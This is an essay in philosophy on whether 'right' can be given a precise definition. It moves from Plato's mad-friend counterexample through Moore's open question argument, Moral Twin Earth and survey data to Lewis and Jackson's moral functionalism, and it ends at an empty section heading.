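# Can moral rightness be given a precise, explicit definition?

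## What would count as a precise definition of "right"

People judge acts right or wrong mostly by rules they learned young, such as keeping promises, not lying, and returning what they borrow. These rules of thumb, or heuristics, usually but not always lead to the correct verdict. Moral philosophers have long disagreed about whether an exact standard underlies them. Some think one does and have tried to write it down in the form "an act is right if and only if ...", with no moral word in the blank. Others think the standard exists but can't be written down, and still others think there is no exact standard.

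One of the oldest discussions comes in the first book of Plato's *Republic*. Cephalus, an old and wealthy man, tells Socrates that the best thing about money is that it lets a person die without having cheated anyone and without debts to gods or men. Socrates asks whether justice, then, simply is telling the truth and giving back what one has received. Suppose a friend lends you weapons while he is in his right mind, then goes mad and asks for them back. Everyone would agree, Socrates thinks, that you ought not to return them, and that you ought not to tell the man the whole truth either. Cephalus concedes, and the definition falls. (The Greek word, *dikaiosunē*, is wider than the English "justice", and "right" or "moral goodness" will often do for it.)

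Returning what you borrow was an excellent rule for ordinary dealings, and nobody in the dialogue concludes that people should stop doing it. Paul Shorey, the translator, notes that banks were rare in antiquity, so returning a deposit was the standard example of just conduct. But a definition, unlike a rule of thumb that only has to hold in most cases, must hold in every case, including ones that have never happened, so a single counterexample refutes it.

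Polemarchus, Cephalus's heir, revises the definition by borrowing from the poet Simonides, who said that it is just to render to each his due. This avoids the counterexample of the mad friend only if "due" has a special sense, since in one sense the weapons plainly are due to the man who lent them. Under questioning, Polemarchus says he means doing friends good and no evil. But anyone unsure whether it is just to return the weapons will be just as unsure whether they are due. The same difficulty arises with a Stoic distinction, recorded by Cicero, between returning a deposit and returning it justly. A rule to return deposits justly has no exceptions, but only because the word "justly" excludes them. Thrasymachus later objects, as Shorey reads him, to definitions made of synonyms. Modern philosophers who want an informative definition make a similar demand. They allow only descriptive terms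 after the "if and only if", that is, words that describe how things are without evaluating them, such as the vocabulary of physics or psychology.

### The word and the property

Lexicographers define "gold" by reporting what speakers mean by the word, while chemists define gold by finding out what the metal is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) traces the contrast to John Locke, who held that the name stands for the idea of a yellow, malleable, fusible body, while the real essence of gold is the constitution of its invisible parts.

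The same entry gives three increasingly strict tests for a definition: whether it has any actual counterexamples, whether it has any possible ones, and whether it captures the sense of the word. "George Washington is the first President of the United States" passes only the first test, because someone else could have been the first president. "Water is H2O" also passes the second, according to Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam's account of such terms. It fails the third, because people used the word "water" competently for centuries without any notion of hydrogen. "A triangle is a three-sided polygon" passes all three.

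Suppose that in every possible case the right acts were exactly those that produce the most happiness. That would define the property of rightness, even if many people who fully understood the word "right" rejected the definition. Two terms can pick out one property without sharing a meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism*, G. E. Moore missed this possibility when he argued that "good" cannot be defined.

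Ordinary speakers leave it to chemists to find out what water is. *Good on Twin Earth* (2014) finds moral terms otherwise much like "water" and "gold", but stresses that we do not defer to scientists about what "good" or "right" refers to, and do not think we should. So a laboratory result alone probably would not establish a definition of rightness as a property.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap described another project, explication, which keeps the central uses of a term and stipulates how to use it in other cases. Set theorists, for example, define the ordered pair ⟨x, y⟩ as the set {{x}, {x, y}}. This definition has odd consequences that no one intended, but mathematicians tolerate them because it preserves the one fact they need, that ⟨x, y⟩ = ⟨u, v⟩ exactly when x = u and y = v. A moral theorist could similarly offer a tidied-up definition of "right". But a person wondering whether to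 hand over the weapons wants to know whether it would be right, and being told that it is "right in the tidied-up sense" may not settle that question.

### Explicit, implicit and indirect definitions

An explicit definition of "right" completes the sentence "An act is right if and only if ..." without using "right" or any other moral word, so that anyone can rewrite a sentence containing "right" without it. The best-known candidate comes from utilitarianism, the view that rightness depends on how much benefit and harm an act brings about. In a version from the philosophy website of Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi, an act is morally right if and only if no alternative to it has higher utility. This definition is still incomplete, because "utility" means the balance of benefits over harms, and "benefit" is an evaluative word until someone defines it in descriptive terms. Classical utilitarians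 defined it as pleasure and the absence of pain.

An implicit definition is a set of statements that use the word and together fix what it applies to. To test whether a set succeeds, logicians use a method due to Alessandro Padoa. They hold everything else constant and look for two different ways of applying the word that both make all the statements true. If there are two, the statements have not fixed what the word applies to. For example, "an act is wrong just when it is not right" and "two acts alike in every descriptive respect are both right or both wrong" fail this test. Both statements remain true if the labels are swapped, so that "right" applies to every wrong act and "wrong" to every right one. A successful implicit definition of "right" would need a richer set of statements that rules out this swap.

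An indirect definition picks out a standard by description without stating its content. Kripke pointed out that we can introduce the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders, without knowing who he was. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* describes morality in the normative sense as the code of conduct that all rational people would put forward under specified conditions. (In the descriptive sense, morality is whatever code a society or person accepts, whether or not anything in it is right.) The normative description needs supplementing, perhaps with a requirement of impartiality, since rational people might all accept a code of prudence too. It must also fit exactly one code, so it fails if rational people would agree on none or would be equally satisfied with several. The sentence "an act is right if and only if that code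 permits it" looks like an explicit definition, but someone who read it would still not know which acts are right.

### Criterion and decision procedure

Critics of utilitarianism have often objected that nobody could calculate all the consequences of every act. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, replied that these critics confuse an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for deciding what to do. Philosophers now call the first a criterion of rightness, and it can be correct even if no one can apply it. Similarly, a high total return makes a stock investment good, but investors may do best by buying an index fund without trying to predict returns.

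Both comparisons come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. The classical utilitarians had already made the same point. Jeremy Bentham did not expect anyone to run his calculation before every moral judgment. Henry Sidgwick thought that people need not consciously aim at the end that supplies the criterion. Calculating can even be wrong by the utilitarian criterion, if people who calculate make more mistakes than people who follow habit.

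Separating the criterion of rightness from the decision procedure has drawbacks. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, thinks consequentialists should recommend a decision procedure dominated by rules, but that it can be problematic for them to then deny rules any role in the criterion. One might also require any moral theory to guide deliberation, a condition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) discusses. A theory fit only for what R. M. Hare called "archangels", ideally informed and rational beings, looks inadequate under that condition. John Stuart Mill answered that long experience has given people secondary principles that guide them well enough.

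Sometimes the agent lacks the facts. In a case from Holly Smith's *Subjective Rightness* (2010), an airplane has hit a skyscraper and a security guard, Pete, must tell the office workers how to get out. His moral code is simply to save their lives. He believes there is an 80 percent chance that the elevators will fail and a 50 percent chance that people on the stairs won't escape in time. He sends everyone to the stairs, and they die. Smith calls his act objectively wrong, because the elevators would have saved them, and subjectively right, because it was the better choice given what he believed. Pete's code was definite but gave him no guidance, because it didn't cover probabilities.

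A definition of "right" therefore has to specify whether rightness depends on the actual facts or on the agent's beliefs, and whether "right" means "permitted" or "required". Smith admits to writing "right" where "obligatory" would be more accurate. The utilitarian formula above covers permitted acts, since if two options tie for the highest utility, both are right and neither is required. In either sense, whether an act is right depends on all the considerations for and against it, taken together.

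### Four possible answers

Suppose a medical researcher notices that a man is ill and needs her help. Caring for him would take resources from research that could help many future patients with the same illness. How she can decide what to do depends on what, if anything, the word "right" refers to.

If a short formula for "right" is correct and its terms are descriptive, someone choosing between two options has only factual questions left to settle. Under utilitarianism, for example, she estimates the balance of pleasure over pain for each option and chooses the option with the larger balance, though her estimates may be wrong.

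An exact theory might instead consist of many rules, with weights or priorities for the cases where they conflict. If helping the man in the room has a weight of 5 and helping each future patient has a weight of 1, then helping six future patients outweighs helping him. But if helping him has strict priority over any gain to others, as some theorists rank rights above every other kind of loss, then no number of future patients can outweigh him. Either way, she can work out an answer if the rules cover her case. According to *Moral Reasoning*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, priority rules are unlikely to cover every contingency, and it is highly unlikely that there will ever be a theory from which people could confidently deduce what to do in every concrete case.

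A complete set of weighted rules in descriptive terms would itself be a long explicit definition. Unlike a short formula, it need not name any single feature that makes right acts right. People might also assemble the rules from their verdicts on familiar cases, and if some of those verdicts were mistaken, the theory would reproduce the mistakes. Two such theories can agree on every case anyone has considered and still disagree about the researcher.

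Perhaps there is an exact standard that people can refer to but cannot spell out. Then treating the man is either right or wrong, and the researcher may even know what would settle it, such as whether the code that all rational people would put forward permits it. She cannot look the code up, but she can estimate what it permits by imitating the process that defines it, which means getting her facts straight and asking how the matter looks from other people's positions. Similarly, Victorian detectives could describe precisely whom they were looking for but could not tell whether a given suspect was that person.

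The remaining possibility is that "right" rests on heuristics with no exact definition behind them. The researcher compares her case with familiar ones, gives each consideration the importance it seems to deserve, and decides. Many cases will still have clear answers, but hers may not, and then learning more facts would not uncover one. The moral codes that societies actually hold may well form a loose family with vague borders, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows, but that does not imply that the code rational people would put forward is vague too. Similarly, the things people regard as food have little in common, and some are not even digestible, but one can still theorise about what people would regard as food if they were rational and fully informed. Bernard Gert took an intermediate position, defending a universal morality while holding that some disagreements over how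 to rank harms have no unique right answer.

### Exactness, error and reflective equilibrium

A theory can be precise and still be false. "An act is right if and only if someone does it on a Tuesday" settles every case. Cephalus's rule was also clear, and Socrates could refute it because it so plainly required handing over the weapons. A case called Transplant also challenges utilitarianism for what it implies rather than for being vague. A surgeon could secretly kill one healthy patient and use his organs to save five, and the theory seems to imply that she should. Some utilitarians accept this and distrust the contrary intuition because they think it evolved for normal situations, but most modify the theory.

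A rule of thumb, or heuristic, can misfire only if some standard makes its answer wrong. On questions of fact, such a standard is easy to find. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people expect a few pages of a novel to contain more words ending in "ing" than words with "n" as the second-to-last letter, which is impossible because every word ending in "ing" has "n" in that position. Moral questions have no such check, so the evidence that moral heuristics err is open to dispute. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2005) holds that we can identify moral errors without endorsing any contentious moral view. Adler (2005) answered that Sunstein's account rests on a controversial position in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about and whether they can be true. Mikhail (2005), in *Moral heuristics or moral competence?*, objected that Sunstein had a theory of performance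 errors without a theory of the competence behind them, as if a linguist had catalogued slips of the tongue without a grammar. Another commentary, *Do normative standards advance our understanding of moral judgment?* (2005), proposed replacing the moral benchmark with "subjective rationality".

Mikhail is right that error requires a standard, but the standard need not cover every case. Everyone in Plato's dialogue agrees about the mad friend. If they are right, Cephalus's rule fails in that case, whether or not anything settles the researcher's dilemma. So the fact that moral rules sometimes fail is weak evidence that rightness has an exact definition.

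With no outside check available, most moral philosophers test proposed principles against their verdicts on cases, and those verdicts against the principles. John Rawls called this the method of reflective equilibrium. A person starts from considered judgments, made when she is informed, calm and has nothing to gain, looks for principles that fit and extend them, and revises one or the other until they agree. In the wide version, which Rawls favoured, she also weighs rival principles and background theories, and may end up with very different views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a variant with no principles, in which judgments need only agree with one another, so the method does not presuppose that a definition exists. Almost nobody had tried to make the method formally exact before Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) built a model of it in *Making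 Reflective Equilibrium Precise*. The method does not guarantee a single result, since two careful people can reach different equilibria, and Rawls acknowledged that even one person might have more than one.

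## Arguments from the meaning of the word

Some philosophers think that nobody could ever complete the sentence "An act is right if and only if ..." in descriptive terms. They argue for this from the meaning of moral words, without testing candidate definitions against cases like the mad friend. The best-known argument of this kind, in G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903), is about the word "good". Moore thought he could define "right" in terms of "good".

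### The open question argument

Moore wanted to analyse good itself into its parts, and he left the question of how people use the word "good" to dictionary-makers. We can explain a chimaera to someone who has never heard of one, by describing a lioness with a goat's head growing from her back and a snake for a tail, because a chimaera has parts. Yellow is simple, meaning that it has no parts, so no description would convey it to someone who had never seen it. Physicists can identify the light vibrations that make us see yellow, but those vibrations are not what we see. Moore thought that good, like yellow, was simple.

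G. E. Moore argued that if "good" does not stand for something simple and indefinable, it either stands for something complex or means nothing at all. As an example of a complex definition, he considered the proposal that good things are those we desire to desire. If that were correct, anyone who asked "Is it good to desire to desire A?" would be asking whether we desire to desire to desire to desire A, and nobody who asks the question has anything so complicated in mind. The same test works against simple candidates such as pleasure, since a person who wonders whether pleasure is good is not wondering whether pleasure is pleasant. Because everyone understands these questions, Moore concluded, "good" must mean something.

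For any proposed definition D, the argument runs as follows:

1. If "good" means the same as "D", then nobody who understands both can sensibly wonder whether things that are D are good.
2. People who understand both can always sensibly wonder this.
3. So "good" does not mean the same as "D".
4. So being good is not the same property as being D.

Moore checked premise 2 against a few definitions and invited readers to try others, but he needed it to hold for every possible definition. The step from 3 to 4 also requires that words with different meanings never stand for the same property. The argument applies equally well to "right", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* points out, because someone can grant that an act maximises pleasure and still ask whether it is right.

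Moore gave the name "naturalistic fallacy" to the mistake of identifying good with some other property that good things have. He also thought that people who make this mistake can't argue with one another. Suppose one philosopher defines "good" as "desired" and tries to refute another, who defines it as "pleasant", by proving that people do not desire pleasure. The first has proved something about psychology, which the second can accept while keeping his definition.

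Henry Sidgwick had earlier noticed a similar problem in Jeremy Bentham, who called the greatest happiness the "right and proper" end of action but elsewhere seemed to use "right" to mean "conducive to the general happiness". Combined, these say that aiming at the general happiness is conducive to the general happiness, which can't serve as a foundation for morality. Prior, in *The Naturalistic Fallacy*, concluded that Moore had exposed an inconsistency in some naturalists without disproving naturalism, the view that moral properties are natural ones. That seems right, because a utilitarian who makes his formula true by definition can't also present it as a substantive discovery about how to live, but he can avoid the inconsistency by giving up one of the two claims.

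### Moore's definition of "right"

According to Moore, our duty is the act that will cause more good to exist in the universe than any possible alternative. A right, or permissible, act is one that will cause at least as much good as any alternative.

He called this "demonstrably certain" and argued for it by elimination. He thought that to call an act our absolute duty is to call it unique in value. It can't be the only valuable thing in the world, or the most valuable, because then the same would be true of every dutiful act, and only one thing can be either. So it can be unique only in that the world as a whole will be better if we do it than if we do anything else. But a woman who thinks she must keep a promise because she made it may not be ranking the act by its value at all. She would then reject the premise that Moore's elimination depends on.

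The definition is exact, but it does not give a procedure for deciding which act is right. Moore accepted that nobody can know all the effects of an act and its alternatives throughout an infinite future, and said that ethics can at most compare the alternatives likely to occur to people.

The definition is also not in descriptive terms, since it contains "good". But while Moore held that the quality good is indefinable, he believed that "the good", meaning everything that has the quality, can be defined. He accepted that Bentham could define "right" as "conducive to the general happiness", provided that Bentham had first established, as a separate claim, that happiness alone is good. So Moore's view leaves room for an exact formula in descriptive terms that picks out all and only the right acts, though he would deny that such a formula follows from the meaning of "good".

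### Sidgwick and Ross on "right"

Sidgwick did not think "right" could be defined, even with the help of "good". In *Methods of Ethics*, he held that the notion "right" and "ought" share is too elementary for any formal definition. He had already rejected the views that "ought" merely reports an emotion in the speaker and that it means breaking a rule will bring a penalty. On careful examination, he found no simpler notions within it. He granted that it had developed out of more primitive thoughts, but saw no reason to think it was made up of them, as a chemical compound is made up of elements. He did not know how to convey the notion to someone who entirely lacked it.

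Sidgwick thought we can still clarify "ought" by relating it to other notions. For example, I cannot think that I ought to do something while also thinking that I cannot do it. And if I am right that something ought to be so, every rational being who judges the matter correctly must agree. Connections like these could start an implicit definition, though Sidgwick did not offer them as one.

The Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross used Moore's own argument against Moore's definition of "right" as producing the most good. The argument is in the first chapter of *The Right and the Good* (1930), which Crisp's *The Right and the Morally Good* reproduces with a commentary. Ross wrote that when an ordinary man says it is right to keep promises, he is not thinking at all of the total consequences, about which he knows and cares little. People also argue passionately about whether pleasure is the only good,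 which they would not do if the claim were true by definition. Ross thought the same was true of the claim that right acts are those that produce the most good. He concluded that "right" could not mean "producing the most good", though producing the most good might still be what makes right acts right.

By then Moore had largely accepted this position. In his later book *Ethics* he wrote that "duty" and "expediency" cannot mean the same thing, because if they did, it would be a tautology that we should always do what has the best consequences. He now treated that principle as self-evident rather than true by definition.

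Ross also rejected theories on which "right" means that an act produces some feeling or opinion in those who contemplate it. He denied that it means "ordained by society", since moral reformers have always been able to tell what is right from what society ordains. He thought that anyone satisfied that such theories fail would probably agree that "right" is irreducible. This is again an argument by elimination, so it doesn't rule out a definition that nobody has proposed yet. Crisp adds that Ross himself defines "right" in other moral words, such as "ought to be done", but this doesn't define it in descriptive terms.

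Crisp also notices that Ross turned Moore's question about what a thing consists of into a question about what a word means. Ross's argument therefore leaves open whether some exact descriptive formula states what makes acts right. His reasons for doubting that such a formula exists come instead from his list of basic duties, which can conflict.

### Does the argument beg the question?

William Frankena objected, in *The naturalistic fallacy* (1939), that Moore had no right to accuse his opponents of a fallacy at the outset. It is a mistake to treat two different properties as one, but a philosopher who defines "good" as "pleasant" believes that there is only one property with two names, and whether he is right is the question in dispute. Moore would say that such philosophers are blind to a quality the rest of us can see, but they could reply that he is imagining it.

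This is a good objection to the charge of fallacy. It is less effective against the open question argument, because Moore did offer evidence, namely that the question seems open when we think about it. But someone who accepts a definition may report that the question seems closed to her, and then Moore has nothing further to appeal to.

Stephen Darwall, Allan Gibbard and Peter Railton (1992) suggested why so many people nevertheless find the question open. We expect someone who judges an act right to see a reason to do it, or to feel some motivation to do it. But for any descriptive property, we seem able to imagine clear-headed people who know that an act has it and don't see why they should care. This explanation doesn't establish Moore's conclusion, since what we seem able to imagine may not be possible, but it gives naturalists more to explain than a feeling about words.

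### The paradox of analysis

A correct analysis apparently has to mean the same as the word it analyses. But then it can't be informative to anyone who understands the word, so every informative analysis must be wrong. C. H. Langford put this puzzle, the paradox of analysis, to Moore in 1942. It is a problem for premise 1 of the open question argument, because that premise would rule out unobvious definitions of any word.

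In PhilPapers' 2020 survey of professional philosophers (*Survey Results*), 24 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that knowledge is justified true belief, 32 percent preferred a different analysis, and 31 percent thought that there was none. All these people understand the word "know", and each can sensibly ask whether a rival's analysis is correct. If being open to that question were enough to refute an analysis, the 31 percent would clearly be right.

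Moore's defenders can answer that a moment's thought removes any doubt that a brother is a male sibling, whereas doubts about definitions of "right" have lasted for centuries. If a ten-word definition were correct, they might add, people would probably have recognized it by now. This is some evidence against short definitions, but much weaker evidence against long ones, because nobody can hold hundreds of clauses in mind and compare them with what they mean by "right". The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a similar answer to Moore, that the standard behind "right" is too large and too hidden from us for the question to feel closed.

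Philosophers still disagree about how much of the argument is sound. According to Nuccetelli and Seay, they generally agree that it does not refute every kind of moral naturalism, but many still accept it as an argument against analytical naturalism, the view that moral words mean the same as some descriptive phrase.

### Water, H2O and Moral Twin Earth

Other naturalists grant that no descriptive phrase means the same as "right" but deny that this matters, since water is H2O even though "water" and "H2O" differ in meaning. If moral properties can be identical to descriptive ones in the same way, the step from 3 to 4 in the open question argument fails.

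Naturalists have to explain how a moral word comes to stand for a property that its users can't describe. Richard Boyd, in *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988), proposed that a word refers to whatever causally regulates its use. People's dealings with H2O have shaped what they say about "water", and over time have made it more accurate. Boyd thought that something similar had happened with "good". He suggested that it refers to a cluster of things, such as friendship, love and cooperation, that satisfy important human needs and tend to sustain one another. We would find out what belongs to the cluster by studying people and societies, and perhaps by trying out different ways of living.

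Boyd compared such clusters to biological species, whose members share many features, though no single feature is essential and some cases are borderline. He accepted that moral terms could have borderline cases too. So even if inquiry into human needs uncovered what "good" refers to, the resulting definition might be inexact, and so might a definition of "right" built on it.

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons argued against Boyd's account of reference in a series of papers from the early 1990s. They adapted Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that the clear liquid in its lakes is another compound, XYZ, instead of H2O. Most people judge that "water" refers to something else there. If we say "Water is H2O" and the inhabitants say "Water is not H2O", we are not disagreeing.

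On Moral Twin Earth, people use "right" as we do, to assess acts and decide what to do. But suppose that our use of the word is causally regulated by a property described by some consequentialist theory, while theirs is regulated by a property described by a theory that forbids certain acts even when they would do more good. Horgan and Timmons suggested that this might be because people there feel guilt more readily than we do and sympathy less readily. Now suppose we say that it would be right for a surgeon to kill one patient to save five, and they say that it would not. On Boyd's account, the two words refer to different properties, so both statements could be true and we need not disagree. Yet it seems obvious that we do disagree about what is right. Horgan and Timmons concluded that causal regulation does not fix what moral words mean.

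Janice Dowell (2016) answered that our intuitions about Moral Twin Earth are poor evidence. Speakers' judgments about "water" are evidence of what it means because those speakers have mastered the word, but nobody has mastered the language of an imaginary planet. This weakens the thought experiment, though the difficulty it raises can also arise between human societies. Two societies may learn to call acts right through different histories, yet when their members argue about punishment or marriage, they do not seem to be talking past each other.

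Naturalists such as David Merli (2002) have also replied that people can disagree about what to do without using words for the same property. The surgeon cannot both kill the patient and leave him alone, so people who urge different choices are in conflict whatever "right" refers to. This explains why the two communities appear to disagree. But if "right" refers to different properties in the two communities, an exact definition for one need not be correct for the other, and the surgeon could know both definitions and still not know what to do.

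Rules of thumb that sometimes give the wrong answer raise a further problem for a causal account. If people have learned to call acts right largely because those acts keep promises or return loans, then those features help to regulate how they use the word. A naturalist must still explain why Cephalus was mistaken about the weapons. Boyd can reply that people correct their rules, as Cephalus did, and that these corrections also shape how they use the word. But it is an open question whether the corrections would lead everyone to the same property.

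### Expressivism and error theory

Expressivists conclude instead from Moore's argument that a person who calls an act right is expressing an attitude such as approval, or a plan to act that way, rather than describing the act. No description of an act is itself an attitude towards it, which would explain why it always seems an open question whether an act that fits a given description is right. It would also mean that there is no property of rightness to define, at least in the sense Moore and Boyd had in mind. Someone could still adopt exact standards for what to approve of, but a person who rejected those standards would not be misunderstanding the word "right".

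Expressivists have trouble with sentences such as "If lying is wrong, then getting your brother to lie is wrong". A person can say this without disapproving of lying, so "wrong" must contribute something other than the speaker's disapproval. Expressivists have proposed several answers, all disputed.

Error theorists think that moral statements describe acts but are false. J. L. Mackie (1977) argued that calling an act wrong implies an objective demand on everyone not to do it, whatever they want, and that no such demands exist. We can define a witch as a woman with magical powers, and the fact that there are no witches doesn't make the definition worse. If Mackie is right, philosophers might likewise define moral words quite precisely, but nothing would have the properties they defined.

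### What philosophers believe

The latest PhilPapers survey was in 2020, and the one before it was in 2009. In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report that they invited 7,685 philosophers, mostly from English-speaking countries, to take the 2020 survey, and 1,785 (23 percent) completed it. Of the 1,719 who answered the question about moral realism, roughly the view that there are objective moral facts, 62 percent accepted or leaned towards realism and 26 percent accepted or leaned towards anti-realism.

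A more detailed question drew 1,024 answers, and respondents could choose more than one option. PhilPapers gives these results:

| View of morality | Accept or lean towards |
|---|---|
| Naturalist realism | 32% |
| Non-naturalism | 27% |
| Constructivism | 21% |
| Expressivism | 11% |
| Error theory | 5% |

Constructivists hold, roughly, that moral truths are whatever a suitable process of reasoning or agreement would produce. The 50 percent who favoured "naturalism" were answering a separate question about philosophical method in general, not morality.

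A survey like this can show which views have substantial support, and it can refute philosophers' claims that "everyone" now rejects Moore. It is harder to say whether it is evidence about morality. Bourget and Chalmers note that philosophers' opinions would be some guide to the truth if philosophy tends to converge on it, but they do not claim that it does. They also warn that respondents may not be typical of the philosophers they invited.

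The respondents also weren't asked whether "right" has an exact definition, and their answers about realism don't settle that question. A non-naturalist can accept an exact formula for which acts are right, as Moore did. A naturalist who agrees with Boyd may expect borderline cases that no amount of research will resolve. A constructivist may be able to offer only an indirect definition.

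## Defining "right" through the whole body of moral belief

Some philosophers think that "right" stands for whatever property comes closest to fitting what we believe about rightness. This could give an exact definition even though ordinary moral beliefs are often vague, some are false, and nobody could list them all, because a poor description can still single out exactly one thing. Suppose a witness says that a thief was tall, limped, drove a red car and had a scar on his left hand. If only one man in town comes close to fitting this description, the police can identify him, even if the scar is really on his right hand. On this view, our moral beliefs pick out a property in much the same way.

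### Lewis's method

The American philosopher David Lewis set out the method in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970). He thought that when a theory introduces new terms, we can use the theory itself to define them in words we already understand. Most philosophers of science at the time thought such definitions were usually impossible.

Lewis illustrated this with a detective story in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972). A detective tells the guests in a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, that X fired three shots into the study, and so on. The guests have never heard the names X, Y and Z, but they understand all the other words. If they find out that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, they must conclude that X is Plum.

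Lewis wanted to treat everyday words for states of mind, such as "pain", as if someone had introduced them in a story like the detective's. He admitted that nobody ever had. But he thought the words might mean what they would have meant if somebody had. Philosophers can treat moral words the same way, in four steps:

1. Collect the platitudes, the commonplaces about morality that competent speakers accept.
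2. Join them into one long sentence, and replace each moral word with its own variable.
3. Say that exactly one set of properties, one for each variable, makes the sentence true.
4. Define "right" as the property that takes the place of the variable for "right".

Suppose there are only two moral words, "right" (meaning "permissible") and "wrong", and only four platitudes:

- Torturing someone for fun is wrong.
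- Giving a thirsty stranger a glass of water is right.
- An act is right if and only if it is not wrong.
- People who believe that an act is wrong are usually less willing to do it.

Put R for "right" and W for "wrong". The long sentence, T(R, W), is then: "Torturing someone for fun has W, giving a thirsty stranger a glass of water has R, an act has R if and only if it lacks W, and people who believe that an act has W are usually less willing to do it." No moral word remains, and the definition is:

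*An act is right if and only if it has R, where R and W are the only pair of properties that makes T(R, W) true.*

Many pairs make it true. W could be the property of being illegal, at least where torture is a crime and giving away water is not. It could also be the property of causing more suffering than one prevents, or of doing something to a person against his will. Four platitudes are too few, but adding more eliminates some candidates. "Some laws require people to do wrong" rules out illegality. "It is right to fail a student who hands in a blank exam" rules out acting against a person's will. "It is wrong to kill one healthy patient to save five" rules out the property involving suffering. But many utilitarians reject that last statement, and it seems unfair to refute them by putting it into the definition. Papineau (1996) raised this problem for definitions of this kind in general,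 asking exactly which assumptions belong in them.

Lewis could include doubtful platitudes because he required the correct set of properties to make most of them true, rather than all. If the detective says that Y went to the attic at 11:17, and it was really 11:37, we can still work out who Y is. Similarly, the list of moral platitudes could include Cephalus's rule about returning what one borrows. If some property fits nearly everything else that people believe about rightness, but returning borrowed weapons to a madman lacks it, then "right" stands for that property and the rule fails in that case. So fallible beliefs could fix an exact standard, which could then show which of them are false.

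Defining "right" by what best fits our moral platitudes requires a measure of how closely a set of properties fits them. Lewis thought near fit was hard to analyse but easy to understand, which may be good enough when a detective gets a time wrong by twenty minutes. In ethics, however, which property fits best may depend on how much weight each platitude gets. Someone who gives the most weight to platitudes about helping people might find that a utilitarian property fits best, while someone who gives more weight to promises and rights might not. If two properties fit equally well, and better than all the others, then on Lewis's view "right" refers to nothing.

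People don't need to be able to state the platitudes. *Moral Kombat* (Elliott and Isserow, 2024) compares folk morality, the moral theory that ordinary people share, to grammar, whose rules people follow without being able to write them down. On this view, a full statement of folk morality might contain complicated principles that would surprise the people who rely on them. It might also treat distinct things as the same, as everyday physics does with weight and mass.

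### Mature folk morality

The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson, who also argues from supervenience that moral properties are descriptive, did most to bring Lewis's method into ethics. Jackson and Pettit (2023), in *Moral Functionalism*, sort the contents of folk morality into three kinds of clause. Input clauses, such as the ones about torture and water, connect descriptions in nonmoral words to moral verdicts. Internal role clauses connect moral words to one another, for example "right" to "wrong". Output clauses connect people's moral beliefs to what they do. If T is the whole theory and x₁, ..., xₙ are variables for its moral words, with xᵢ in the place of "right", then:

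*y is right if and only if there are properties x₁, ..., xₙ such that y has xᵢ and T(x₁, ..., xₙ) is true.*

To support this, Jackson and Pettit point to how people argue about utilitarianism. Critics object that it would allow us to punish the innocent, that it demands too much, or that nobody could live by it. Utilitarians answer that these implications look acceptable after careful reflection. Jackson and Pettit think that if utilitarians could dispel every such objection, they would have nothing left to prove, because utilitarianism would have turned out to fit the clauses that give moral words their meaning.

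Other views can explain these arguments too. Ross, who thought "right" was indefinable, also tested theories against what thoughtful people believe about promises and other duties. He could say such beliefs are evidence about which acts are right, much as thermometer readings are evidence about temperature without being part of what "temperature" means.

Today's folk morality can't be T, because parts of it are inconsistent. For example, people's first answers to different versions of the trolley problem often conflict. In each version, someone can save several people from a runaway trolley, but one other person will die as a result. Jackson therefore proposed using mature folk morality, the theory people would end up with after criticising their moral beliefs, dropping the bad ones and removing the contradictions.

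This improves the definition, but we can't yet state it, because we don't know which of our present beliefs would survive and so can't write out T. Until somebody does, "right" is defined only indirectly, as whatever fills a certain place in a theory nobody has seen. Knowing T would not be enough to tell us which property that is, just as the detective's story does not contain the name "Plum". To apply the definition, the medical researcher deciding whether to treat the man in front of her or continue her research would have to find out what mature folk morality contains, and then which property best fits it.

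The definition may also be circular. Jackson and Pettit say that we may need to drop attitudes that we "rightly realize need to be jettisoned". If "rightly" were part of the definition, it would leave a moral term unexplained, as "due" does in Polemarchus's account of justice. Someone could avoid this by defining mature folk morality as whatever people would in fact agree on after a thousand years of discussion. But then agreement produced by a thousand years of effective propaganda might also count, unless the definition describes the discussion in enough detail to exclude propaganda, without calling the discussion fair or reasonable in a moral sense.

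Jackson and Pettit give an optimistic and a pessimistic view of whether discussion would lead everyone to the same moral theory. The optimist expects very substantial agreement in the end. Jackson and Pettit suggest that many moral philosophers must be optimists, since they write books to convince one another, but this shows what philosophers hope for and is only weak evidence that they would reach agreement. The pessimist expects several consistent theories that overlap a good deal but not completely. People who held different theories would then mean slightly different things by "right", and some of their apparent disagreements would be merely verbal. Jackson and Pettit admit that this would be a serious drawback.

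One might object that the meaning of "wrong" stays the same while we argue about whether euthanasia is wrong, so it can't depend on how the argument turns out. Defenders of Jackson's account reply that what people mean by a word and what they say with it are closely connected. Two people can disagree about whether a mushroom is poisonous, but only if they agree on what it takes to be poisonous. This reply is more convincing for "poisonous" than for "wrong", because chemists can state what it takes to be poisonous before they test anything, whereas on Jackson's account, what it takes to be wrong depends partly on verdicts people have yet to reach.

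There may be no property that fills the role of "right." Suppose folk morality includes a very strong output clause, that nobody can believe an act is right without wanting someone to do it. If no property has that effect on everyone who believes an act has it, then no act is right. Jackson and Pettit would rather weaken the clause. Physicists similarly once considered atoms indivisible by definition, and when they learned that atoms could be split, they kept the word and dropped the requirement. Weakening the clause is sensible, but it gives people another choice about what "right" will mean, and different choices could lead to different properties.

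### The permutation problem

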